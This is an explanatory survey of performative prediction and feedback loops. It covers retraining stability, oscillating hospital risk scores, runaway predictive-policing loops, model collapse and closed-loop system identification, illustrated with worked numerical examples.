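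The system and the model can each be in or out of equilibrium. Brown and colleagues define a *stable pair* as a distribution and a model such that the distribution persists while the model is deployed, and the model is the best one for it. After a year with a score of 50%, the ward has nearly settled at 30%, but the pair is not stable because retraining would change the score. Brown and colleagues define the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss after the data have settled. This ignores earlier losses, which could matter a great deal if settling takes years.

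The data may also never settle. If they depend too strongly on their own previous state, they can alternate between two distributions even if the model stays the same. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the dependence is weak enough. They also found that retraining can fail in a population with memory when it would have worked in one without.

Memory also affects fairness. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants. One group adjusted its features to the newest model, another to the previous model, and the third to the model before that. The applicants' starting features came from a real credit dataset, but their responses followed an assumed formula. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest. The difference then disappeared, so an evaluation of the settled system would not have shown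 it.

The researchers concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, weaken this assumption by letting the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. They mention music platforms, where listeners' tastes may reflect years of recommendations.

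### Drift from outside

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, deal with changes that would have happened anyway. In their framework, the distribution in round *t* is a mixture,

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where Pₜ is a distribution that the model cannot affect and αₜ is its share of the data.

Suppose half of the hospital's records come from clinics that ignore the score and have a 50% complication rate. The stable score then satisfies *s* = ½(0.5 − 0.4*s*) + ½(0.5), which gives about 41.7%. If a new antibiotic lowers the clinics' rate to 40%, the stable score falls to 37.5%, even though the hospital's doctors respond to the score as before.

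Because the target can move, Lee and Zrnic measure a learner's *regret*, which is the performative risk of the deployed model minus that of the currently stable model, summed over all rounds. They also define a version that uses the optimal model instead of the stable one. The outside data dilute the feedback, so retraining can handle a more sensitive population, but if those data change quickly, the stable model does too.

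Both effects appeared in simulations based on a credit dataset of 30,000 people. When the outside distribution jumped randomly every round, regret was lower if its share faded quickly, but when the distribution stayed fixed, regret was lower if its share remained large. Low regret here means only that the learner keeps up with the stable models, which may be far from optimal.

The mixture also leaves out an important kind of drift, in which D(θ) itself changes. If the hospital's own patients started taking the antibiotic, the score's effect on their complication rate would probably change. Lee and Zrnic define regret in a way that still makes sense in that case, but they leave its analysis to future work.

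### Whether an optimal model is a good one

Performative risk usually measures prediction error, and a model can have very little error while doing great harm. In the earlier example, patients got no ECMO (the machine that oxygenates the blood) because a model gave them a 0% chance of survival. They died, as predicted, so the model's loss for this group was zero. No model can have a lower loss, so the prediction is both stable and optimal for these patients.

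The measure can also penalise a score that helps patients. In the example hospital, a score of 100% for everyone in the group would get them all treated and cut complications to 10 per 100 patients. But its squared error would be 0.9, higher than for any other score. The score with the lowest performative risk is about 39%, which leaves about 34 complications per 100 patients.

Perdomo, the 2020 paper's lead author, similarly concluded from his later work on public forecasts that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

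Another version of the objection concerns people who can change their features through effort or expense, such as loan applicants. Economists usually assume that all of them respond rationally and with full knowledge of the model. A bank that assumes this will raise its threshold to keep out unqualified applicants who improve their numbers, so qualified applicants have to do more to meet it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, of the assumptions about behaviour in a broad class, the usual one leads to the optimal rule with the highest *social burden*, roughly the effort or expense qualified people need to be accepted. Allowing for imperfect responses gives less demanding rules.

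The framework also allows losses other than prediction error. The hospital could count each complication as a loss of 1. The optimal score would then be 100%, which is right if the treatment has no side effects or costs. But this loss doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct, so all models have the same loss on any given set of records. Every model is therefore stable, and the hospital can't use the records to choose between them. To find the optimal score, it would have to know how the complication rate responds to the score. The score would also represent a choice of treatment policy rather than an estimate of anyone's risk.

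Hardt and Mendler-Dünner respond differently, by using the framework to evaluate models as well as to train them. They cite a 2018 study of lending by Liu and colleagues, which accounted for the fact that a default costs the lender money and also leaves the borrower poorer. It found that common fairness rules may not improve a disadvantaged group's long-term position compared with lending without them. A test of accuracy on past loans could not have shown this. The objection is therefore strong against low performative risk as a goal, but the distribution map can still describe what a model does to people.

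To use the map this way, an evaluator has to learn it from data. One method is to record every prediction and estimate how the outcome depends on the features and the prediction together. This can work if similar people receive different predictions, for instance because the predictions are partly random. If the prediction is a fixed, smoothly varying function of the features, the evaluator generally cannot separate the prediction's effect from the effect of the features.

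## What repeated retraining does

A developer who finds that a deployed model no longer fits the data will usually retrain it. If the old model helped shape those data, the new one will shape the next batch differently, and the developer may soon have to retrain again. Perdomo and colleagues call this cycle *repeated risk minimisation*. Each round has three steps:

1. Deploy the current model, θₜ.
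2. Collect data from D(θₜ), the distribution that this model produces.
3. Find the model θₜ₊₁ with the lowest expected loss on those data, and return to step 1.

In the example hospital, this means repeating the naive update. A score of *s* leads to a complication rate of 0.5 − 0.4*s*, which becomes the next score. The scores start at the policy-free figure of 50%, move to 30%, 38%, 34.8% and 36.1%, and settle near 35.7%. Each round reverses the direction of the error and shrinks it to 40% of its previous size, because the formula has a slope of −0.4.

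If the doctors instead favour patients with good prospects, the observed rate is 0.1 + 0.4*s*. The scores then fall from 50% to 30%, 22% and 18.8%, and settle near 16.7%. Each round would enlarge the error in the same direction if the slope were above 1, and would overshoot by more than the last if it were below −1.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved a version of this rule for models with any number of parameters. It has three conditions:

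- The loss is *strongly convex*. It curves upwards in every direction, and its gradient (its slope with respect to the parameters) grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum.
- The loss is *smooth*. Its gradient changes by at most β when the parameters or the data move by one unit.
- The sensitivity ε of the distribution map is less than γ/β.

There is then exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

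If two models' parameters are a distance *d* apart, sensitivity means the data they produce differ by at most ε*d*. Smoothness means this difference changes the gradient of the loss by at most βε*d*, and strong convexity means the minimum then moves by at most βε*d*/γ. So when βε/γ is less than 1, retraining each model on its own data brings the two closer together. Retraining is then a contraction, and repeating a contraction always leads to a single fixed point.

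The hospital's loss is squared error, so γ and β are both 2. Retraining is therefore certain to settle if the sensitivity is below 1, and here it is 0.4.

Retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is not met. Suppose a model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is *y* = εθ with ε > 0, and the loss is *y*θ. For a fixed *y*, the loss is linear in θ, so it is convex but not strongly convex. If θ is positive, *y* is also positive, and retraining sets θ to −1 to minimize the loss. That makes *y* negative, so the next round sets θ to 1. Retraining keeps alternating between these two values, however weak the feedback is.

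Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. About 45% of these people had defaulted. The lender predicted default from ten features with logistic regression. In each round, applicants adjusted three of the features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Each adjustment was ε times the model's weight on that feature and did not affect whether the applicant repaid.

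Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. In this simulation γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the theorem applies only when ε is below about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only tested value that met this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a developer can't conclude from failing it that retraining won't settle. In a variant where the lender took one small step towards the best model instead of refitting completely, none of the tested values met the corresponding condition, but retraining still settled for the small ones. The simulation also doesn't show how real applicants behave, because the researchers chose the formula for the applicants' response.

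### Scores that alternate for ever

Now suppose the hospital responds more sharply to the score. It treats nobody in the group at a score of 20% or below and everybody at 45% or above, and the share it treats rises evenly in between. At a score of 50%, every patient gets the treatment and 10% have the complication, so the next score is 10%. At that score, nobody gets the treatment and 50% have the complication, so the score returns to 50%. The scores keep alternating, and whether patients are treated depends on the round in which they fall ill.

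A stable score exists at about 31.5%, but the curve has a slope of −1.6 there. If the hospital started at 32%, successive retrainings would give 30.8%, 32.7%, 29.6%, 34.6%, 26.7%, 39.3% and 19.1%, and the scores would then alternate between 50% and 10%.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed this pattern. They assumed that a higher score always leads to more intervention and so to lower risk, in which case exactly one score matches the risk it leads to. Their theorem states that if the curve's slope at that score is −1 or below, naive updating never converges, unless it starts exactly there, and tends towards an alternation between two values. (A slope of exactly −1 is really a borderline case, because some curves with that slope do settle, slowly.)

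With repeated retraining, the scores either settle on one value or end up alternating between two. A higher score this round leads to a lower one next round and a higher one the round after, so any two starting scores are back in their original order after two rounds. Every second score therefore keeps moving in one direction until it levels off.

The slope depends on both how doctors use the score and how well the treatment works. Improving the model's fit without changing the policy will not stop the alternation. Liley and colleagues constructed a case in which the fitting method improves from round to round while the measured performance gets worse. They warn that a hospital might then reject an update that is better than the model in use.

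### What a settled score measures

If the scores settle, they match the risk that remains after people act on them, which Liley and colleagues describe as a score predicting its own effect. They don't match the untreated risk, which is still 50% in the original example.

Suppose a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. A risk score that includes the drug prompts doctors to take patients off it, and fewer of those patients are admitted. If an analyst then fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, the drug looks safer than it is.

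Retraining can also put patients in the wrong order. Suppose the hospital has a second group of patients, whose risk is 40% with or without the treatment. The original scores are 50% for the first group and 40% for the second, so the first group gets more treatment. After repeated retraining, the first group's score is 35.7% and the second group's is still 40%, so the hospital gives more treatment to the second group, which the treatment doesn't help. Liley and colleagues prove more generally that a settled score doesn't always minimise bad outcomes for a given amount of intervention.

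Naive updating does no harm if nobody acts on the score. It can also suit someone forecasting outcomes under current practice, such as a manager planning next month's beds. For treatment decisions, Liley and colleagues suggest modelling the interventions explicitly, controlling them directly, or keeping a holdout set of patients for whom the hospital computes no score.

They also propose keeping the old scores in use and adding new ones on top. Doctors first act on the original score, then on a score for the risk that remains, and so on, so each score has a clear meaning. In a simplified model, this layering can bring every patient to the same level of risk, the level at which doctors neither add treatment nor withdraw it. But reaching that level may cost far more than the hospital can afford, and with some response curves the scores fluctuate chaotically.

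### Predictions that run away

The hospital's feedback loop counteracts errors, but predictive policing can reinforce them, even if the crime rate never changes, because police find crime mainly where they patrol. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 60% of visits to district A and 30% of visits to district B. A fair estimate would put two-thirds of the crime in A. A police department starts by dividing its patrols equally, then repeatedly refits its model on the latest discoveries and allocates patrols in proportion. District A's share of patrols rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The share reaches the correct figure after one round but keeps rising, because each round doubles the ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B.

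*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) proves that a department can't escape the loop just by keeping its old records. The paper represents the records as an urn with a red ball for each crime found in district A and a black ball for each one found in district B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends a patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

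With the discovery rates above, the red share slowly tends towards 100%. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the red share reaches about 91% after some 19,500 visits. If the two districts have the same crime rate, the red share settles at a level that depends largely on chance in the early visits. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

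Under their correction, when a patrol finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. When 90% of the balls are red, a discovery in A has a 10% chance of adding a ball and a discovery in B has a 90% chance. This cancels the effect of unequal patrols, and the red share converges to two-thirds. The method still needs patrols in both districts, because weighting cannot recover crimes that were never discovered.

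Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, and Ensign and colleagues found that including them weakens the loop without removing the bias. Suppose residents report an average of 0.6 crimes a day in A and 0.3 in B, and the department adds these to the urn too. Without the correction, the red share settles at about 73% instead of 67%.

The urn model leaves out deterrence. Perdomo and colleagues note that extra patrols may prevent crime, which would make the loop partly self-defeating. So the result proves that biased recording alone is enough to cause a runaway loop, but it doesn't show how strong the loop is in any real city.

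### Signals that survive retraining

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a more optimistic account. It assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model:

average outcome = *a* × signal + *b* × prediction.

The signal could be the quality of a video, and *b* the strength of the feedback. Suppose clicks depend 10% on quality and 90% on the prediction, because the platform gives videos with high predictions a better position. Each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining gap between prediction and quality. After 22 rounds, about 90% of the original gap is gone, whatever the first model predicted.

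If *b* is above 1, ordinary retraining diverges. Hardt shows that a developer can prevent this with *regularisation*, a penalty on large predictions normally used to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of strength δ, each update is divided by 1 + δ, and retraining settles if *b* is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. For example, with *a* = 0.1, *b* = 1.5 and δ = 1, the predictions settle at 0.2 times the signal. These predictions put the videos in the right order but are on the wrong scale, so they are good enough for ranking but not for telling a doctor a patient's risk.

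Hardt also shows how to recover the signal from two retrainings, without waiting for the model to settle. In the hospital example, the signal is the untreated risk. The first three scores were 50%, 30% and 38%. The score fell by 20 points and then rose by 8, so *b* = −8/20 = −0.4. The second score, 30%, is the signal minus 0.4 × 50%, so the signal is 50%. This works only if the response is linear and nothing else changes between rounds.

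The claim about ranking also requires the feedback to be equally strong in every case. Hardt's own formulas for unequal feedback allow the order to change, as it did for the two groups of patients. Policing violates the basic assumption because the number of crimes found in a district is the number of patrols *multiplied* by the discovery rate, so no part of it is independent of the model. Residents' reports add an independent part, which is why they stop the complete runaway.

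### Generative models trained on their own output

Text and image generators produce data directly, and some of their output ends up on the web, where developers collect training data for later models. Training on this output can make later models worse, a decline called *model collapse*. Whether this happens depends largely on whether developers replace their old data with new data or add to it.

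Suppose a developer fits a bell curve to 100 real measurements, generates 100 new values from the fitted curve, throws the real ones away and fits the curve again. The usual estimate of the variance is on average 1% too low, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean. Replacing the data every generation compounds this error, so after 100 generations the expected variance is about 37% of the original, and it eventually shrinks towards zero. The mean also drifts at random. Rare cases are especially likely to be lost, because an item missing from one generation's sample may never return. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument that the damage may therefore come earlier and be more severe for languages with little text online.

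Keeping all the data limits the loss of variance. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved that the shortfall in expected variance then never exceeds twice its original value, however much generated data the developer adds. With 100 real measurements, the expected variance stays above 98% of the true value. They credit Kazdan and colleagues (2025), among others, with showing earlier that degradation is unbounded when new data replaces the old and bounded when data accumulates.

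A bounded error can still be permanent. Turgeman and Tirer considered the ratio of fresh real data to the whole accumulated pool in each round. They showed that the fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if the sum of these ratios grows without limit. Any fixed share of real data in each new batch is enough, even if the developer can't tell which data are real. If the batches stay the same size, the share can even shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, but not as fast as 1/√*t*.

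However, convergence can be extremely slow. Turgeman and Tirer show that it slows once generated data make up more than half of each batch. In Hardt's version for language models, if 10% of each new batch is real and the developer trains on all batches so far, halving the remaining error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. If the developer trains on only the latest batch, the error halves about every seven rounds.

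Hardt's calculation seems to favour replacement, but it assumes unlimited data in every round and so leaves out the sampling error that causes collapse. Accumulation keeps new sampling errors small, but it also preserves old mistakes. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) illustrates the danger of replacement with an image-style generator whose output became more and more scattered when only 10% of each training set was real and the rest came from the latest model. A developer who can identify the real data could keep it and discard old generated data, but reliable detection is still an unsolved problem.

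*Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of the subject, cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict Turgeman and Tirer, because their generator improves as the developer refits it, whereas the synthetic data in Dohmatob's proof have a fixed error. Turgeman and Tirer's proofs cover only bell curves, but their experiments with an image generator agreed with the theory.

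### Finding a stable model

A hospital with a single score can find the score's stable value by trial and error. It raises the score when the complication rate is above it and lowers the score when the rate is below it. This method would find the stable score of 31.5% under the steep policy, where retraining failed.

With many parameters, there may be no such shortcut. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that stable models still exist in their setting when εβ/γ, the factor in the convergence theorem, is only slightly above 1. But finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method can do this for all games. The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift along a straight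 line. It concerns the worst case, so particular problems may still be easy.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids this obstacle by letting the developer choose at random among several models. It uses *no-regret* algorithms. Regret here is the total loss of the models a developer deployed, minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. (Lee and Zrnic's regret instead compares each model with the currently stable one.) An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero whatever data arrive. Farina and Perdomo proved that a random choice among all the models such an algorithm has deployed is approximately stable, with an error equal to the average regret. This means that no single model would do much better on the data this mixture produces.

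The proof needs no assumption about how people respond to a deployed model, because a no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. The guarantee therefore covers any response, however strong or abrupt.

Retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest, is a simple no-regret method for strongly convex losses. If the hospital with the steep policy does this, with the same number of patients in each round, including the policy-free one, its scores are 50%, 30%, 31.3% and 31.5%, and they no longer alternate.

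The method also handles a policy that has no stable score, such as treating only people who score above 20%. The scores then approach 20%, with about one round in four at exactly 20% and the rest slightly above. Perdomo's method for public forecasts gave the same mixture, which has the same weakness here as a guide to risk.

A runaway loop can end in a stable state, so stability doesn't rule one out. If every patrol goes to district A, all the discovered crime will be in A, as the model predicts.

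Randomising over past models also requires many deployments, each of which affects people. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method uses the data from each deployment to rule out some of the possible models, then computes how often to use each model it has tried. For a model with *d* parameters, it needs roughly *d* × log(1/*α*) deployments to reduce the error to *α*. Halving the error adds about *d* deployments, whereas earlier methods had to double or quadruple the total. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixture gives a single stable model, so the developer doesn't have to randomise.

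They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when the required error is small. A few dozen deployments might be enough for a model with ten parameters, but not for one with millions. Large neural networks also usually have non-convex losses, and Farina and Perdomo constructed a non-convex loss for which even the best mixture of models is far from stable.

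## Why data is collected with the policy switched off

Repeated retraining uses whatever data the current policy produces, but many developers prefer data collected without the policy. A policy reacts to the system, so its actions are correlated with unobserved disturbances, and a model fitted to data collected with the policy on mixes the system's behaviour with the policy's.

For example, in a house with a thermostat, the heater works harder on cold days, but the house is still slightly cooler than usual. An analyst who has records of the heating and the indoor temperature, but not of the weather, will find that more heating goes with lower temperatures, and could wrongly conclude that the heater cools the house.

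### The size of the bias

Let *y* be the number of degrees by which the house is above its target temperature, *u* the heater's output above its usual level, and *v* the unseen effect of the weather. Suppose that

*y* = *b*·*u* + *v*

*u* = −*k*·*y* + *r*.

The analyst wants to know *b*, the effect of one unit of heating. The thermostat's strength is *k*, and *r* is deliberate variation, such as extra heating at times that somebody picked by coin toss. Solving the two equations gives

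*y* = (*b*·*r* + *v*)/(1 + *bk*)

*u* = (*r* − *k*·*v*)/(1 + *bk*).

The weather now appears in both. Regressing *y* on *u* means fitting a straight line whose slope is the covariance of *y* and *u* divided by the variance of *u*. Since *r* and *v* are independent, the slope is

(*b*·var *r* − *k*·var *v*)/(var *r* + *k*²·var *v*).

If *b* and *k* are both 1, the correct answer is 1. Without any deliberate variation, the estimate is −1. When *r* and *v* have equal variance, the estimate is 0, as if the heater did nothing. When *r* has nine times the variance of *v*, it is 0.8, and for the estimate to come within 1% of the correct answer, *r* must have 199 times the variance of *v*. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because the formula gives the value that the estimate converges to with unlimited data.

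When *r* is absent, the estimate is −1/*k* whatever the value of *b*, because the thermostat's rule, *u* = −*k*·*y*, can be rearranged as *y* = −*u*/*k*. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, describe this as a known failure of some common methods, which return the inverse of the feedback instead of the system's response.

With the thermostat off, *k* is 0 and the estimate equals *b*, the correct value. But somebody still has to vary the heating, because if the heater stays at one setting, the variance of *u* is also 0 and the records contain no information about *b*.

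### Recording what the policy reacts to

One remedy is to record the weather and give it to the model. This works if the records cover everything the policy reacts to and the actions still vary enough among otherwise similar cases.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, simulated a controller that pushes a ball towards a line. Each push is about a fifteenth of the ball's distance from the line and on average moves the ball by that amount, so the ball is still about 14 times that amount from the line afterwards. In the data, stronger upward pushes therefore go with lower next positions. Even with the ball's current position as an input, a model trained in the standard way predicted that a stronger upward push would leave the ball lower.

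Their method reweights the training data to resemble what would be collected under a policy chosen to expose the model's worst errors. After this training, the predicted responses came much closer to the true ones. The theory assumes that the original policy gave every action some chance in every situation, so reweighting can make the most of rare variation in the data but cannot supply variation that is missing.

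Changing the policy can also supply the missing variation. Gustavsson and colleagues analyse a system in which today's value depends on yesterday's value and yesterday's action. Suppose a house keeps 0.9 of yesterday's deviation from its target, each unit of heating adds 0.5 degrees, and the heating is −*k* times the deviation. With *k* = 1, the deviation shrinks to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 of its size each day. A house that keeps 0.4 of the deviation and has a heater with no effect would produce the same records, so we couldn't tell the two apart even if we knew *k*. But with *k* = 0.6, the real house keeps 0.6 of the deviation. Lowering *k* by 0.4 raises this fraction by 0.2, so the heater's effect is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

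Two versions of a policy can therefore be enough, without switching it off. The analyst has to plan for this because, as Gustavsson and colleagues point out, one generally cannot tell afterwards from a running controller's records whether they were informative enough.

### Open-loop and closed-loop experiments

Control engineers call fitting a model to a system's inputs and outputs *system identification*. An experiment is *open-loop* if the inputs do not depend on the outputs, and *closed-loop* if a controller keeps reacting to the outputs during data collection. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (Evers, Voorhoeve and Oomen, 2020) gives a version of the bias formula above that applies at each frequency, with the power of the signals in place of their variances.

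Engineers like open-loop experiments partly because simple methods work on the data. Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* lists several standard methods that give accurate models in open loop but biased ones in closed loop. The bias can be hard to notice. In one of Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), students analyse 10,000 measurements from a closed loop, and their estimate of the system's response has a peak that the real response doesn't have. The noise and the feedback together produce this peak, and the calculated uncertainty around it is small.

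A good controller also cancels much of the variation that the experimenter adds. In the thermostat example, only a fraction 1/(1 + *bk*) of *r* reaches the heater. With *b* = *k* = 1, this doubles the standard error of even an unbiased estimate, so the experimenter needs four times as many records as in open loop. With *k* = 9, the experimenter needs 100 times as many. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) derives the general result that estimates are least accurate at the frequencies where control is best.

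Open-loop experiments are not always feasible. Unstable systems, such as many drones, need their controllers to keep them from crashing. In living organisms and economies, the feedback is part of the system and nobody can remove it. Linköping University's exercises suggest that the most common reason is the expense of turning off the controllers in factories, heating systems and waterworks, which record data around the clock during normal operation.

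### Three ways to use closed-loop data

Gustavsson and colleagues sorted the methods for closed-loop data into the three groups that engineers still use.

The *direct* method fits the output to the input as if there were no controller, but it models the disturbance as well as the system. It relies on a delay somewhere in the loop. If the model correctly predicts each disturbance from earlier ones, the remainder is new noise, which the controller has not yet had time to react to. Enqvist explains that this gives the right answer, with the best possible accuracy, if the data are varied enough and the model can describe both the system and the noise. In an example with 10,000 samples, a model with the correct structure for the system was biased until a proper noise model was added. *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* shows that the method also fails if the sensors are noisy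 or the disturbances at different points in the loop are correlated.

The *indirect* method fits the output to *r*, which the weather doesn't affect. In the thermostat example, the slope is *b*/(1 + *bk*), or 0.5. An analyst who knows *k* is 1 can solve for *b* and get 1. One who believes *k* is 0.8 will get 0.83, so any mistake about the controller carries over into the model. Real controllers often depart from their nominal rule, for example when a heater reaches its maximum output.

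The *joint input-output* method avoids this problem by fitting both *y* and *u* to *r*, then dividing the slope for *y* by the slope for *u*. Both slopes are 0.5 here, so the estimate of *b* is 1. Evers and colleagues, who class the method as indirect, recommend it for motors because engineers often don't know the controller exactly. It is also the most natural of the three methods for social systems, since nobody can write down an exact formula for how doctors react to a patient.

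The last two methods need a record of *r*. When *r* and *v* have equal variance, regressing *y* on *u* gives 0, while the joint method gives the correct answer, 1, from the same experiment. A developer who adds random variation to a policy should therefore log the random part separately from the final action.

### Neural networks in the loop

More flexible models don't remove the bias. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues developed an indirect method for neural networks in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025). Their model combines a copy of the known controller with a trainable network that is always stable. The controller can stabilise the resulting model, as it does the real system, whatever the network learns. Training uses *r* as the input, which removes most of the correlation between input and noise.

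The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that a controller steers towards a target. With weak deliberate variation, the indirect method scored 0.94 out of 1 at predicting the robot's movement without the controller, and an ordinary network trained by the direct method scored 0.84. Making the variation five times as large raised the scores to 0.98 and 0.88 but also pushed the robot well off its intended path. With the controller on, both models trained with weak variation scored above 0.99. A developer who tests a model only while the policy is running may therefore miss large errors in its predictions of what would happen without the policy.

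*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of noise on a similar robot. It scored predictions on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. As the noise's standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 2, the score fell from 82.9 to −7.0 for the direct version of the model and from 86.7 to 60.9 for the indirect version. The direct model's errors were correlated with the measurement noise, so it had partly learned the noise as if it were the robot's behaviour.

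Another experiment used a system that is unstable without its controller. The direct methods always produced a stable model, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that switching the controller off is safe. In 10 of 40 training runs, an ordinary network trained by a direct method produced a model that the controller could not stabilise, although the same controller stabilises the real system.

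These results come from simulations with an exactly known controller. When the system or the controller is nonlinear, the indirect method reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

### A case for leaving the controller on

Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, asked which data lead to the best controller rather than the most accurate model. They assumed the model can describe the true system exactly, so all its errors come from limited, noisy data. Under this assumption, the best data for a broad class of design methods come from a closed loop, with a controller running. For two common design goals, the best controller to run during the experiment is the ideal one, which the engineer doesn't yet know.

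The practical version starts by collecting data in open loop, uses that data to design a provisional controller, and collects the rest with that controller running. Given enough data, this produces a better controller than an open-loop experiment of the same length. This is a good reason not to assume that policy-free data is better for every purpose. But the result depends on having the right kind of model, including a correct description of the disturbances, and a hospital model that lacks some of what doctors see at the bedside does not meet that condition.

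### Where policy-free data come from

The easiest data to get are logs from before deployment, which show what happened under the ordinary practice of the time. They can show an action's effect only if practitioners varied the action for reasons unrelated to the outcome, or if the logs contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. A doctor who gives more treatment to patients who look worse is acting like a thermostat with *k* above 0. Switching off a risk score therefore doesn't open the loop as switching off a thermostat does, because doctors still adjust treatment to how patients look. The same bias can be present in records made years before anyone built a predictor.

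An experiment with the policy off measures the same thing under current conditions. A hospital might hide the score for a few months, or never compute it for a randomly chosen holdout set of patients. Comparing outcomes with and without the policy gives its overall effect, but not the effect of each action it recommends.

Switching off a policy also disturbs the system, which may take time to settle. Engineers traditionally discard the data collected just after such a change. Evers and colleagues instead estimate the after-effects along with the system's response, which shortens the experiment. Their method assumes that the after-effects fade, as they would in a stable machine but might not in a town whose drivers have changed their habits.

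Random or scripted actions are the best source for learning what actions do, because they set *k* to 0 while keeping *r*. A script fixed in advance works as well as random choice because it cannot respond to disturbances. Abdalmoaty and Smith, for example, drove their simulated system with a signal that switches between two levels in a fixed, irregular pattern. Randomised clinical trials apply the same principle to patients. Estimates from such data cover only the actions and conditions that the experimenter tried, and some of those actions may be harmful. Where switching the policy off completely is unacceptable, partial randomisation can add some *r* while the policy stays on.

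### What ordinary practice does to the estimate

In the original hospital example, nobody in the group got the treatment before the score existed, so the records collected without the policy showed the untreated risk. This is rarely true of real records. Suppose doctors were already treating a quarter of the group, choosing patients who looked unwell in a way that nobody recorded. These patients have an 80% risk without treatment and the others have a 40% risk, so the group's average untreated risk is still 50%. Treatment cuts any patient's risk to a fifth of its untreated level.

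Out of 100 patients, the doctors treat 25, and 4 of them have the complication. Of the 75 others, 30 have it. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, distinguish four quantities that a clinical model might estimate from such records. In this example, if treatment always starts before a complication could occur, they have four different values:

| Quantity | What it counts | Value |
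|---|---|---|
| Risk ignoring treatment | Complications, with or without treatment | 34% |
| Composite risk | Complications or treatment, whichever comes first | 55% |
| Risk while untreated | Complications before any treatment | 30% |
| Hypothetical untreated risk | Complications if nobody got the treatment | 50% |

A model fitted to the policy-free records in the usual way estimates the first quantity, 34%. Leaving out the treated patients raises the estimate to 40%, which is still too low because those patients had the highest risk. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that only the last quantity can guide the decision to start treatment. The other three depend on how often doctors treat patients, so they become wrong as soon as the predictions change that rate.

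QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, has this problem. Its developers excluded people who were already taking statins, but did not account for statins that people started later. In *Treatment Drop-in*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) use that phrase for treatment that begins between the prediction and the outcome. If statins work, drop-in makes the recorded risk lower than the untreated risk. According to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, British guidelines recommend considering statins for anyone whose QRISK estimate is above 10%. Some people with estimates just below 10% may therefore have an untreated risk above it.

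Evidence from trials can correct for drop-in. In the hospital example, suppose the records show who got the treatment, and a trial has found that it cuts risk to a fifth. Multiplying the treated patients' 16% complication rate by five gives their untreated risk, 80%. Averaging this with the other patients' 40%, weighted by group size, gives the correct 50%. The calculation is valid only if the treatment cuts risk by the same proportion in the patients doctors choose to treat as in those in the trial. Sperrin and colleagues consider adjustment with trial results pragmatic and promising.

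In practice, the problem matters more in some cases than in others. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart-disease prediction in New Zealand, compared several ways of predicting risk under an intervention and found that a simple non-causal model often agreed with the causal ones. Data from patients who were never treated would avoid the problem, but van Geloven and colleagues note that such data are rare, often old, and may not reflect today's patients.

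### Deciding who needs action, and forecasting what will happen

Policy-free data suit decisions about who needs an action that ordinary practice doesn't already provide. If the hospital wants to use the score to assign an extra nurse's visit on top of usual care, the relevant risk is the 34% that patients face under usual care. If it is deciding who gets the treatment itself, the relevant risk is the 50% they face without it. The estimate should leave out the action being decided on and include the other care that patients will receive.

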